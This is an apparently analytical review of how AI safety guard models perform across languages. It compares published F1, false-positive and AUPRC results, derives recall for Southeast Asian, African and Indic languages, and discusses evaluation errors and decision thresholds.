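WildGuard's row is probably wrong. Its F1 on English responses from the same source is 52 in the SingGuard Team's results and 75 in the Qwen Team's, so the problem also affects English. WildGuard's output answers three questions, starting with whether the user's request is harmful. The SingGuard Team used the first safe-or-unsafe verdict in each guard's output, which for WildGuard could be the verdict on the request rather than on the response.

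The flag rates fit this explanation. In the multilingual test, WildGuard flagged about 29% of prompts and 28% of responses. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of prompts but only 11% of responses, as expected when many harmful prompts receive safe answers. WildGuard's 20% false positive rate is therefore poor evidence that it overflags responses in other languages. It is unclear whether its collapse in Arabic consists of missed harmful responses, although a similar collapse on Arabic prompts is common among guards trained only in English.

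The SingGuard Team also scored responses from RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity dataset. F1 is nearly useless here because about 95% of the responses are labelled harmful, so a program that labelled everything harmful would score 97.4. Granite Guardian had the highest F1, 97.3, with recall of 99.99%, but the published figures imply that it also flagged practically all the safe responses.

### Meta's figures and outside tests

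In Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 4 scores 10 F1 points lower outside English than in English, and results from outside Meta agree fairly well. Joshi and colleagues used PolyGuardPrompts to test the model in five of the seven languages in Meta's average (French, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai). Its F1 score averages 52 in those languages and 66 in English, a loss of 14 points, and the loss in Hindi exceeds 20 points.

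Llama Guard 3 is not always more accurate in the languages Meta officially supports. In the outside results on the same test, it averages 64.4 in the five supported languages and 63.5 in the three unsupported ones (Arabic, Chinese and Japanese). Thai, which is supported, has the lowest score of the eight.

For Llama Guard 3, the developer's figures and the outside ones are much further apart, even in English. The guard's English F1 score on PolyGuardPrompts is 69.7. If its recall there matched the 93% on Meta's model card, its precision would have to be about 56%, but its precision in the pooled results is 96%.

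The difference most likely comes from the test data and what each test counts as harmful. Across the seven English response tests in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Llama Guard 3's F1 ranges from 45.2 to 89.8. That range is more than six times the model's loss in Arabic on PolyGuardPrompts. A developer choosing a guard for Arabic needs to check both that it works in Arabic and that its definition of harm fits the product.

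### Why some guards hold up

Common explanations for why some guards are more accurate than others are safety training in many languages, a multilingual base model (the general language model that the developer fine-tunes into a guard), and model size. Most pairs of guards differ in all three and in their training data, so the tables above cannot separate the causes. A few controlled comparisons come closer to separating them.

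The best evidence concerns multilingual safety training. Joshi and colleagues compared Nemotron v2 with a version they trained on machine translations of the same English dataset. Both models are built on Llama 3.1 8B. On Nemotron responses, the two models scored almost the same in English (87.3 and 87.7), but multilingual training raised the average in the other eight languages from 77.9 to 85.2. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of training in more languages, although translation also multiplied the number of training examples.

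The gain was smaller on less familiar material. On PolyGuardPrompts, the same change raised the average score outside English from 67.6 to 70.8, while the English score again barely changed. Adapting the examples to each culture before translation made no clear difference to either response score. Nemotron v3 improved further on PolyGuardPrompts after the team added synthetic jailbreaks and stricter filtering, so that improvement can't be attributed to translation alone.

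A guard also seems to need only a few training languages. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of a guard on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each on 17. Going from two languages (English and Hindi) to four (adding Arabic and Japanese) raised F1 on PolyGuardPrompts responses from 68.1 to 73.3, while training on 12 languages gave 73.2. Training in one language evidently helps a guard recognize harm in others, at least among languages that the base model already handles.

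The effect of the base model is harder to establish. Kumar and colleagues used the same data to train versions of PolyGuard from two base models of similar size. The response scores were 74.1 with Qwen2.5 7B and 73.8 with Ministral 8B. But both base models are multilingual, so the comparison does not show how a guard model would perform if its base model handled Arabic or Thai poorly.

WildGuard and Nemotron v2 were both trained on English safety data, but in the Qwen Team's run, WildGuard lost 30 points in Arabic and Nemotron v2 lost 13. This may be because Llama 3.1, the base of Nemotron v2, understands Arabic better than the older Mistral model under WildGuard. However, the two guards were also trained on different safety data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the base model. Comparing WildGuard with PolyGuard does not isolate it either, because PolyGuard's developers changed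 the base model, translated the data and added real conversations.

The Qwen Team attributes Qwen3Guard's results in the "Others" column, which it describes as languages with limited training coverage, to its base model. That column includes German, Portuguese and Thai, and responses in each of these languages made up more than 1.3% of the guard's training data, or over 16,000 examples. Safety training in those languages could explain the scores equally well.

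The effect of model size is easier to isolate, since developers often train several sizes on the same data. PolyGuard's 0.5B version (half a billion parameters) scores 66.8 on responses, 7 points below the 7B version from the same Qwen2.5 family. Qwen3Guard in strict mode averages 73.9 at 0.6B, 77.7 at 4B and 77.2 at 8B. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores about 3 points lower in the "Others" languages than in English, and the largest scores 1.4 points lower. Increasing size therefore improves overall scores more than it narrows the gap with English, and most of the improvement is reached by 4B.

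ShieldGemma is a partial exception, since its 27B version scores 2.6 points higher than its 9B version in English and 6.5 points higher in Arabic. Small size cannot explain Llama Guard 4's low scores, though, because it has 12 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the smallest Qwen3Guard, and scores 20 points lower on average. We can learn little about any single cause by comparing Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, because Meta replaced the base model and added image moderation at the same time.

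### One guard, one test, two scores

Kumar and colleagues, who built PolyGuard-Qwen, reported an average F1 of 74.1 on PolyGuardPrompts responses. The Qwen Team measured 74.0, and Joshi and colleagues measured 74.2 on nine of the languages, but Zhao and colleagues reported 57.

Random variation cannot explain a difference of 17 points on a test this large. Label mapping (how an evaluator turns a guard's output into "safe" or "harmful") is not a promising explanation for PolyGuard either, since it already gives a yes-or-no verdict on the response. Qwen3Guard does require an evaluator to decide whether "controversial" counts as safe or harmful. But its strict and loose modes differ by less than two F1 points on this test in the published comparisons, whereas Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 71 for the 4B and 8B versions, about 7 points below the Qwen Team's averages.

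Missing context could be part of the cause. Kumar and colleagues gave the guards in their comparison both the prompt and the response, but Zhao and colleagues' template for BabelGuard has a single slot for the text to be judged. If Zhao and colleagues also gave the other guards the response alone, a short answer such as "Yes, that works" would not show what it endorsed.

That would probably lower every guard's score, however, and the losses are very uneven. Llama Guard 3 and 4 score only 3 to 4 points lower in the table by Zhao and colleagues than in the Qwen Team's results. Nemotron v3 scores 13 points below the figure from its own developers, and PolyGuard 17 below. Llama Guard returns one verdict, but PolyGuard and Nemotron return separate verdicts for the prompt and the response, so an evaluator can read the wrong one, as seems to have happened with WildGuard.

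A rough calculation supports the possibility that an evaluator mistook the guard's prompt verdicts for response verdicts. About 43% of the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, compared with 17.7% of the responses. If the guard judged every prompt correctly and every harmful response followed a harmful prompt, this mistake would produce 100% recall, 41% precision (17.7/43), and an F1 of about 58. The reported score is 57. The match may be a coincidence, and only a rerun that kept both verdicts could confirm the cause.

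The discrepancy changes whether BabelGuard or PolyGuard ranks higher. Zhao and colleagues found that BabelGuard, their own 7B guard, had an F1 of 70 on these responses and beat PolyGuard by 13 points. They resampled the test items 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 8 to 13 points for the lead. Resampling measures how much the result depends on which items are in the test, and it cannot detect a mistake in how the guards were run. If PolyGuard's score were 74, BabelGuard would be 4 points behind, although its own score might also rise with a different input format.

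*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports the same scores as the Qwen Team, to the decimal, for all seven guards from other developers, so its table adds no independent evidence about those models. Wang and Li reported an average of 97.2 for their own guard, about 19 points above the next best.

The English pairs in PolyGuardPrompts come from WildGuard, and each of the seven other guards has response scores on the two sets that differ by no more than 1.5 points. Wang and Li list 85.8 for their guard on WildGuard's English responses and 93.5 on the English responses in PolyGuardPrompts. This 7.7-point gap makes their PolyGuardPrompts result hard to accept.

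## Misses and false alarms in lower-resource languages

Most guard models lose far more accuracy in Burmese or Tamil than in French or Spanish. The most detailed public figures come from the general part of SEA-SafeguardBench, for which Tasawong and colleagues published each guard's F1, AUPRC and FPR in all eight languages. They did not publish recall, which would show how many harmful responses each guard missed, but it can be calculated from F1 and FPR because every language has 251 harmful and 349 safe responses.

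### Calculating recall from F1 and FPR

If a test set has P harmful and N safe responses, a guard catches recall × P of the harmful ones and wrongly flags FPR × N of the safe ones. Putting these counts into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2 × recall × P / (recall × P + FPR × N + P)

Solving for recall gives

recall = F1 × (1 + FPR × N/P) / (2 − F1)

In this benchmark N/P is 349/251, or 1.39. Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 79.5 and an FPR of 7.4% in English, so

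recall = 0.795 × (1 + 0.074 × 1.39) / (2 − 0.795) = 0.73

In Burmese its F1 is 56.6 and its FPR is again 7.4%, so

recall = 0.566 × (1 + 0.074 × 1.39) / (2 − 0.566) = 0.44

The guard model caught roughly 183 of the 251 harmful responses in English and 109 in Burmese. It wrongly flagged 26 safe responses in each language, so the 23-point drop in F1 from English to Burmese comes entirely from missed harmful responses.

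The published figures are rounded to one decimal place, which changes the derived recall by only a fraction of a point. The 29-point gap is also far larger than the sampling error.

A program that labelled every response harmful would have an F1 of 59.0 on this test. Tasawong and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models as classifiers, giving them a list of 14 harm categories. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, flagged 99.1% of the safe Burmese responses as harmful but still had an F1 of 58.9, about two points above Llama Guard 3 8B's.

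The table covers all nine guard models with published response figures. Each cell gives derived recall, then the published FPR, both in percent. The table includes Indonesian as a better-served language from the same region.

| Guard | English: derived recall / FPR | Indonesian: derived recall / FPR | Tamil: derived recall / FPR | Burmese: derived recall / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 27 / 2.0 | 25 / 1.4 | 20 / 1.4 | 2 / 0.0 |
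| ShieldGemma 9B | 53 / 8.6 | 49 / 7.4 | 48 / 6.9 | 28 / 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 70 / 14.3 | 60 / 8.9 | 50 / 20.9 | 16 / 10.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73 / 7.4 | 67 / 4.9 | 65 / 7.7 | 44 / 7.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67 / 6.9 | 56 / 4.9 | 57 / 29.5 | 33 / 10.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 79 / 24.9 | 72 / 18.6 | 33 / 16.6 | 16 / 18.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 89 / 32.1 | 83 / 27.8 | 68 / 27.2 | 73 / 39.5 |
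| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 92 / 33.8 | 86 / 25.8 | 76 / 22.9 | 78 / 24.9 |
| LionGuard 2 | 84 / 40.7 | 84 / 45.8 | 50 / 39.0 | 21 / 15.2 |

All nine guards have lower derived recall in Tamil and Burmese than in English, meaning they miss a larger share of harmful responses. In each of the two languages, the FPR rises by more than a point for only two of the nine, so extra false alarms depend on the guard.

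### Guards that almost stop flagging

ShieldGemma 2B flagged four of the 600 Burmese responses. All four were harmful, so its false positive rate was zero, but its derived recall was only about 2%. Used as a filter for a Burmese chatbot, it would miss nearly all harmful responses. Even in English, it caught only 69 harmful responses.

ShieldGemma 9B shows the same change to a lesser degree, with derived recall and FPR in Burmese both about half their English values. LionGuard 2, a small multilingual moderation model, flags 41% of safe English responses and 15% of safe Burmese ones, while its derived recall drops from 84% to 21%. When Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, is used as a classifier, its derived recall similarly drops from 79% to 17% and its FPR from 20.1% to 3.4%.

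This failure is easy to overlook in a live product because users complain when a filter blocks a harmless answer, and a guard that flags almost nothing causes few such complaints. A falling false positive rate would look like an improvement unless the developer also had labelled harmful responses in Burmese to check for misses.

Lowering the decision threshold would catch some of the misses, but probably not all, because ShieldGemma 2B also ranks Burmese responses much less accurately than English ones (AUPRC is 57.2 for Burmese and 79.1 for English).

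### More misses with level false alarms

Llama Guard 3 8B has a false positive rate between 4.9% and 9.5% in all eight languages. Its derived recall is 73% in English, between 63% and 67% in six of the Southeast Asian languages, and 44% in Burmese. A developer who checked only false alarms would miss these differences in recall.

Thai is the only one of the seven languages that Meta officially supports for this guard, but the guard's derived recall in Thai, 63%, is slightly lower than in Tamil or Vietnamese. The differences among these six languages are small enough to be noise, but official support brought no visible advantage in this test or on PolyGuardPrompts.

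Two smaller guards can barely tell harmful Burmese responses from safe ones. PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B flags 16% of the harmful responses and 18% of the safe ones, so its flags don't help identify harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 1B flags 16% and 11%, respectively. Both guards still flag responses regularly, so a log of their flags would look much like a working filter's.

### Errors in both directions

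Llama Guard 4 wrongly flags 24 of the 349 safe responses in English and 103 in Tamil. Its derived recall also falls, from 67% in English to 57% in Tamil. In Burmese, it makes more errors of both kinds than in English, with more misses than false alarms.

In Indonesian, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, the same guard's FPR is 2.9% to 4.9%, lower than in English, but its derived recall is only 49% to 56%. Meta found the same pattern in its own tests outside English. An average over all the Southeast Asian languages would combine results from Thai, where the guard flags too little, with results from Tamil, where it flags too much.

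Llama Guard 4 also raises many false alarms on Tamil user prompts. Tasawong and colleagues report an FPR of 45.4% on Tamil prompts and 36.3% on Burmese ones, compared with 9.2% on English ones. A quirk in the safe Tamil responses is unlikely to explain the false alarms, because they also occur on prompts and because other guards flag few of those responses. Llama Guard 3 8B flags 7.7% of them and ShieldGemma 9B flags 6.9%.

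PolyGuard-Qwen 7B also misses harmful responses and flags safe ones in Burmese, but it flags about a third of the safe responses even in English, so most of its false alarms are not due to the language. A team that adopted it for its 73% derived recall in Burmese would have to accept that it flags two in five of the safe responses in this test.

Guards with similar F1 scores can need opposite fixes. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 score of 57.8 in Tamil, where it raises four times as many false alarms as in English. Llama Guard 3 8B scores 56.6 in Burmese, where it misses twice as many harmful responses as in English.

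When harmful responses are rare, Llama Guard 4 would block far more safe Tamil responses than harmful ones. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 Tamil responses, of which 10 are harmful. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 6 of the 10 harmful responses and block about 292 of the 990 safe ones. In English, it would catch about 7 harmful responses and block about 68 safe ones. These figures probably overstate the false alarms in ordinary traffic, because 100 of the 349 safe responses in the benchmark answer harmful prompts and may be harder to judge than everyday chat.

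### Whether the translations are to blame

A guard could miss a harmful Burmese response because translation had removed the harm. Fluent speakers reduced that risk by editing every translation in this benchmark, and the results of larger general-purpose models suggest that the harm mostly survived.

On the Burmese responses, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama Guard 3 8B have similar FPRs (8.0% and 7.4%), but derived recall is 70% for Llama 3.3 70B and 44% for the guard. About a quarter of the harmful responses therefore contain signs of harm that the larger model could use and the guard could not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b provides even stronger evidence that the harm survived translation. Its derived recall falls only from 87% in English to 82% in Burmese, with an FPR of about 23% in both. If translation had made many harmful responses harmless, its recall should have fallen further.

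These general-purpose models are not obviously better filters. Llama 3.3 70B also flags less in Burmese than in English. In English, its derived recall is 90% and its FPR is 26.4%. Gemma 3 27B is more consistent, with derived recall of 95% in English and 94% in Burmese, but it flags too much in both languages, including about 46% of the safe responses.

### Size and training data

Model size matters much more in Burmese than in English. Llama Guard 3 8B's derived recall is 3 points higher than the 1B version's in English and 28 points higher in Burmese. PolyGuard-Qwen 7B leads the 0.5B version by 10 points in English, 35 in Tamil and 57 in Burmese, though some of that lead comes with extra false alarms.

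This is probably because small models retain less of the languages that are rare in their training text. A 1B model can learn enough English to recognise instructions for a crime, but may have learned too little Burmese to understand the same instructions. Size alone is not enough, however, since Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, has a lower derived recall than Llama Guard 3 8B in all eight languages.

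The other obvious remedy is more training data in the language, which language models can now write in bulk. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated about 870,000 examples for each language in the benchmark and trained new guards on them. Native speakers reviewed a sample and judged about 8% of it poor in both writing and labels. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, the language in which these guards most need the data, and the generated text there sometimes switched between Burmese, Thai and English. The main comparisons in *SEA-Guard* use AUPRC, which doesn't show how many of the new guards' errors are misses and how many are false alarms.

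Results for prompts understate the loss of recall on responses. For prompts, of which 349 are harmful and 251 safe, the same calculation gives Llama Guard 3 8B a recall of 79% in English and 57% in Burmese. That is a loss of 22 points, compared with 29 on responses.

### What the misses did to one safety comparison

Tasawong and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3 8B to grade the safety of ten AI systems' answers to the benchmark's general prompts in English and the Southeast Asian languages. The guard labelled 90.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's English answers safe and 83.6% of its answers in the other languages. Gemma 3 27B appeared marginally safer outside English, with 94.8% of its English answers labelled safe and 95.2% of the others.

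The guard's errors affect both comparisons. Its derived recall averages 62% over the seven Southeast Asian languages, compared with 73% in English, so it probably missed a larger share of harmful answers in those languages. False alarms seem to have mattered less. The guard flagged under 2% of GPT-4.1's answers in either setting, so it rarely flags safe answers of that kind.

Dividing each measured harmful rate by the guard's recall gives a rough correction that ignores false alarms. For Llama 3.1 70B, the harmful rate rises from 9.1% to 12.5% in English and from 16.4% to 26.5% in the other languages, which widens the gap from 7 points to 14. For Gemma 3 27B, the corrected rates are 7.1% in English and 7.8% in the other languages, whereas the measured rate was higher in English.

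The correction is crude because it assumes that the guard catches the same share of harmful answers from these systems as it did among the benchmark's translated responses.

### African languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested guards on conversations in ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The conversations contain both user messages and AI responses, and the guard has to decide whether the AI system's responses break a given policy. They started from difficult English questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google-led project. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that youth protects them from the health risks. The benchmark was built in four steps:

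- GPT-5 turned each question and its local context into a policy of five to eight rules.
- Two other language models wrote conversations of three to five turns. In one version the AI system follows the policy, and in the other it breaks at least one rule.
- Google Translate put the policies and conversations into the African languages.
- A language model scored the translations, and a pair stayed in the test set only if both its policy and its conversation scored above 70%.

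The final test set has 2,307 conversations in the African languages. The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, in three settings.

| Guard | All in English | African conversation, English policy | African conversation and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
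| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

DynaGuard and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models accept a policy as part of their input. The other guards have fixed category lists, which may explain some of their low English scores. These guards also seem to have received the policy text, since their scores change when only the policy's language changes. They don't normally take a policy as input, which is another reason to give more weight to the change between columns than to the English scores.

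The F1 scores also bound recall, even without an FPR. If conversations that follow the policy are about as common as those that break it, as the construction suggests, then N/P is 1 and recall = F1 × (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1). Since FPR is between 0 and 1, recall is between F1 / (2 − F1) and twice that value.

For gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, the derived recall is at least 91% in English and at most 70% when both the conversation and the policy are in an African language. For Qwen3Guard, it is at least 47% in English and at most 36% with African-language conversations and an English policy. Both guards therefore miss a larger share of violations in the African languages, whatever their false-alarm rates. NeMoGuard, an English-trained guard from NVIDIA, catches at most 1.4% of violations when both the conversation and the policy are translated. ShieldGemma 2B similarly flags almost nothing in Burmese.

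CultureGuard, NVIDIA's multilingual guard, instead raises more false alarms in the African languages than in English. Abdullahi and colleagues found that it missed its largest share of violations in English, but its F1 is 20 points lower in the fully translated setting. Its F1 in English requires a recall of at least 77%. If its recall in the African languages is no lower than that, its F1 of 67.0 implies that it flagged at least 52% of the conversations that followed the policy.

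PolyGuard scores lower in all three settings than the 66.7 a program would get by flagging every conversation in a balanced set, though its scores look stable.

The share of wrong labels also varies by language. In the fully translated setting, it averaged 24% across models in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, compared with about 50% for guessing. Languages with less text generally had more wrong labels, but the figures for Luganda and Nyanja are uncertain because they come from only 74 and 39 test conversations.

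An unknown part of the losses comes from translation. Native speakers reviewed only 20 pairs in each of four languages, and Abdullahi and colleagues applied the quality cutoff chosen from those reviews to the other languages. Before filtering, the average score of the translated policies was 93% in Swahili but 43% in Igbo. The test sets also differ in content, because the English set has more conversations than any of the African-language sets.

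Poor policy translations can explain at most part of the losses, because six of the eight guards already lose at least 12 points when the policy stays in English. They may explain why gpt-oss-safeguard 120B loses another 30 points when the policy is translated. With the same change, the general-purpose model of the same size, gpt-oss-120b, loses 16 points, and DynaGuard gains 8. The fully translated setting therefore tests how well a guard reads both the policy and the responses. A developer who supplies the policy can avoid part of this problem by keeping the policy in English.

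Tests on prompts in African languages also show that the direction of the errors depends on the guard. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards they tested tended to flag harmless ones. Their dataset can't be used to measure recall on harmful responses, because the responses it contains are refusals of unsafe requests or appropriate answers to safe ones.

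*AfriGuard* points to another difficulty with real traffic, which is that AI systems' answers can be garbled or incomplete. Azime and colleagues had a language model rate answers to these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 74 out of 100 for linguistic quality in English and 8 in the African languages. Many answers failed to help with a harmful request only because they were garbled or incomplete. Translated test responses are mostly much more readable, so they show little about how a guard handles broken text.

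### Indic languages

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) report response scores in English and ten Indic languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. They used Google Translate to extend NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset to these languages and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on the training portion.

The resulting guard, IndicGuard, is almost equally accurate in all eleven languages. On the combined test, its F1 on responses is 89.4 in English and ranges from 87.9 (Gujarati) to 89.0 (Hindi) in the other ten. But its training and test data come from the same sources and the same translation system. The scores show that a small model can learn this task in ten Indic languages, but they don't measure how well it would judge responses that an AI system wrote directly in those languages.

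These F1 scores are averages over the safe and harmful classes, so they are not comparable with F1 for the harmful class alone. The published "recall" is also a weighted average. It weights the share of correct labels in each class by that class's share of the test set, which makes it equal to accuracy. A guard could score high on this measure and still miss many harmful responses. Bramhecha and colleagues do not report an FPR either, so the split between misses and false alarms is unknown.

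The comparison with CultureGuard is more informative, because Hindi is the only one of the ten Indic languages in that guard's safety training. On ordinary responses, CultureGuard scores 87.1 in English, 85.3 in Hindi and between 82.8 (Malayalam) and 86.7 (Gujarati) in the other nine. Its safety training in other languages evidently carries over to these nine. Scores drop more on jailbreaks, from 94.5 in English and 94.9 in Hindi to about 85 in Urdu and Malayalam.

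The same guard lost about 20 points in the African languages. Its underlying model may be better at the Indic languages, but the tests also differ. The Indic test uses translated material from the dataset NVIDIA trained the guard on, while UbuntuGuard requires the guard to apply unfamiliar rules to unfamiliar conversations.

IndicGuard's lead over CultureGuard is smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. CultureGuard's response scores for the combined test are identical to those from a test without jailbreaks, apparently by mistake. On the separate tests, with all languages pooled, IndicGuard leads by about 2 points on ordinary responses and 3 on jailbreaks, but CultureGuard is slightly ahead on ordinary responses in Gujarati.

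Bramhecha and colleagues also tested IndicGuard on six languages not included in its safety training. Its F1 on responses was 84.3 in Nepali, 84.1 in Assamese, 82.8 in Maithili, 81.6 in Sanskrit, 80.5 in Dogri and 78.1 in Konkani. These scores are 4 to 10 points below its average in the ten Indic training languages. Transfer from related languages therefore works fairly well, but even in this familiar material the guard mislabels more than a fifth of the Konkani responses.

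### Languages that still have no response results

Developers can say a guard supports a language even when no published test has measured its accuracy on responses in that language. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard in 13 languages and presented it as covering 100. They tested it on machine-translated benchmarks, including in 11 lower-resource languages outside the training set, such as Hausa, Sinhala, Pashto and Georgian. Kazakh, one of the 100 languages, is not among those 11. Most of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so good scores on them would be little evidence that the guard classifies responses accurately.

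The response test sets in SEA-SafeguardBench, PolyGuardPrompts, Nemotron, BabelSafe, UbuntuGuard and IndicGuard include no Central Asian language. They also omit Javanese, Lao, Khmer, Amharic, Oromo, Shona and Wolof, although *AfriGuard* has labelled prompts in the last four. The six benchmarks therefore provide no recall or FPR for any guard in these languages. The results in Burmese and Tamil are a poor basis for guessing, because the same guard can flag too little in one and too much in the other.

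## From score to label: thresholds, ranking and script

A guard model can miss a harmful response for two reasons. It may score harmful responses higher than safe ones but still below the decision threshold, in which case lowering the threshold recovers the missed responses. Or its scores may no longer separate harmful responses from safe ones and come out in nearly random order. A lower threshold then adds false alarms about as fast as it catches harmful responses.

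AUPRC helps to separate these cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If a model scored responses at random, its top 10, top 100 and top 500 would each contain, on average, the same share of harmful responses as the whole test set. Precision would therefore stay at that share as recall rises, and the AUPRC would equal it. In the general part of SEA-SafeguardBench, random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 42.

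Tasawong and colleagues calculated each guard's score from the probabilities of its "safe" and "unsafe" answer tokens. The table gives the resulting AUPRC on general responses, multiplied by 100.

| Guard | English | Indonesian | Malay | Thai | Vietnamese | Tagalog | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 79.1 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 57.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 78.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 70.3 |
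| Llama Guard 3 1B | 82.8 | 79.9 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 78.6 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 92.1 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 87.3 | 77.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 88.1 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 77.8 | 78.2 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 74.5 | 48.0 | 55.2 | 42.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 80.1 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 89.1 | 77.9 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 87.5 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
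| LionGuard 2 | 73.9 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 54.8 | 46.6 |

ShieldGemma 2B's scores for Vietnamese responses are clearly too low. Its AUPRC is 75.9, but its F1 is only 31.4 and its derived recall 19%. ShieldGemma 9B ranks the same responses only slightly better (AUPRC 78.0) but catches 49% of the harmful ones, so most of the difference comes from how high the scores are relative to the threshold. The smaller model has the same problem in English, where its ranking is marginally better than the larger model's but its F1 is 22 points lower. Adjusting only the Vietnamese threshold would therefore leave the problem in English.

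Llama Guard 3 1B cannot tell harmful responses from safe ones in Burmese. Its AUPRC of 45.1 is so close to chance that a random ordering could match it by luck, and PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B (42.6) and LionGuard 2 (46.6) do about as poorly. Changing the threshold does not fix this. Precision stays near 0.42, so F1 rises with recall and is highest when the guard flags every response.

Many of the other results show both faults. Llama Guard 3 8B ranks Burmese responses about as well as ShieldGemma 9B ranks English ones, but its figure for Burmese is 15 points lower than its figure for English.

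Among the strong guards, Qwen3Guard 8B's AUPRC falls least between English and the seven Southeast Asian languages, from 91.3 to an average of 89.8. Llama Guard 3 8B's falls from 92.1 to 86.8. Tasawong and colleagues do not give Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 or FPR on these responses, so we do not know where its scores lie relative to the threshold.

### The usual threshold is too high

Tasawong and colleagues also varied the threshold for three models. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds, so the usual threshold of 0.5 understated how well both guards could perform. Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, flagged too much at every threshold, and its results barely changed.

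Some of this follows from how F1 is defined. F1 is twice the number of harmful responses flagged, divided by the total number of flagged responses plus the total number of harmful ones. If a response has probability p of being harmful, flagging it adds 2p to the top of that fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises on average only if p is more than half the current F1. If a guard's scores were accurate probabilities and its best F1 was 0.8, its best threshold would be 0.4.

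A peak near 0.1 is much lower than that. It suggests responses scoring around 0.1 were harmful perhaps 30% to 40% of the time, so the scores badly understated the harm in this benchmark.

Using a threshold of 0.1 in a live product would still be a mistake, because 42% of the benchmark's responses are harmful. Suppose that only 1% of responses in real traffic are harmful, and that harmful and safe responses otherwise look the same as in the benchmark. A score that corresponded to a 40% chance of harm in the benchmark would then correspond to a chance of about 1%. The right threshold depends on the language, how common harm is and how serious a false alarm would be.

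Thresholds also work poorly for ambiguous content. Tasawong and colleagues found that the three guard models they examined frequently gave scores close to 0 or 1 to responses that annotators had labelled "sensitive", a category on which people often disagree. They had expected middling scores. A developer who sent every response scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reviewer would miss much of the material that most needs human review.

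The confident low scores, though below the threshold, still partly rank harmful responses above safe ones. On the benchmark's cultural responses in Southeast Asian languages, with sensitive responses counted as harmful, Llama Guard 3 8B has an average F1 of only 21.8 but an average AUPRC of 65.0, where chance is about 38. The results are almost the same for English responses (21.2 and 67.1), so language is not the main cause of this pattern.

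Some products allow only a few thresholds. Google's Model Armor, a commercial filter, returns one of four levels, so a developer has only three useful places to put the cut-off.

### What a threshold for each language would cost

The published curves are not broken down by language, but a simple model gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose that the scores, on a suitable scale, form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe responses and one for harmful ones. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

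d = z(recall) − z(FPR)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes recall and FPR together but leaves d alone. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the derived recall and published FPR give a d of 2.05 in English and 1.28 in Burmese. To match its English recall of 73% in Burmese, the guard would need an FPR whose z is 0.61 − 1.28 = −0.67, which is about 25%.

The table applies the same calculation to six cases.

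| Guard and language | Recall / FPR now | The guard's English recall | Estimated FPR at that recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B, Vietnamese | 19% / 1.7% | 27% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B, Indonesian | 56% / 4.9% | 67% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Vietnamese | 66% / 7.7% | 73% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, Burmese | 44% / 7.4% | 73% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B, Tamil | 57% / 29.5% | 67% | 39% |
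| Llama Guard 3 1B, Burmese | 16% / 10.9% | 70% | 62% |

These are estimates, but in all six cases the model implies an AUPRC within about four points of the published one.

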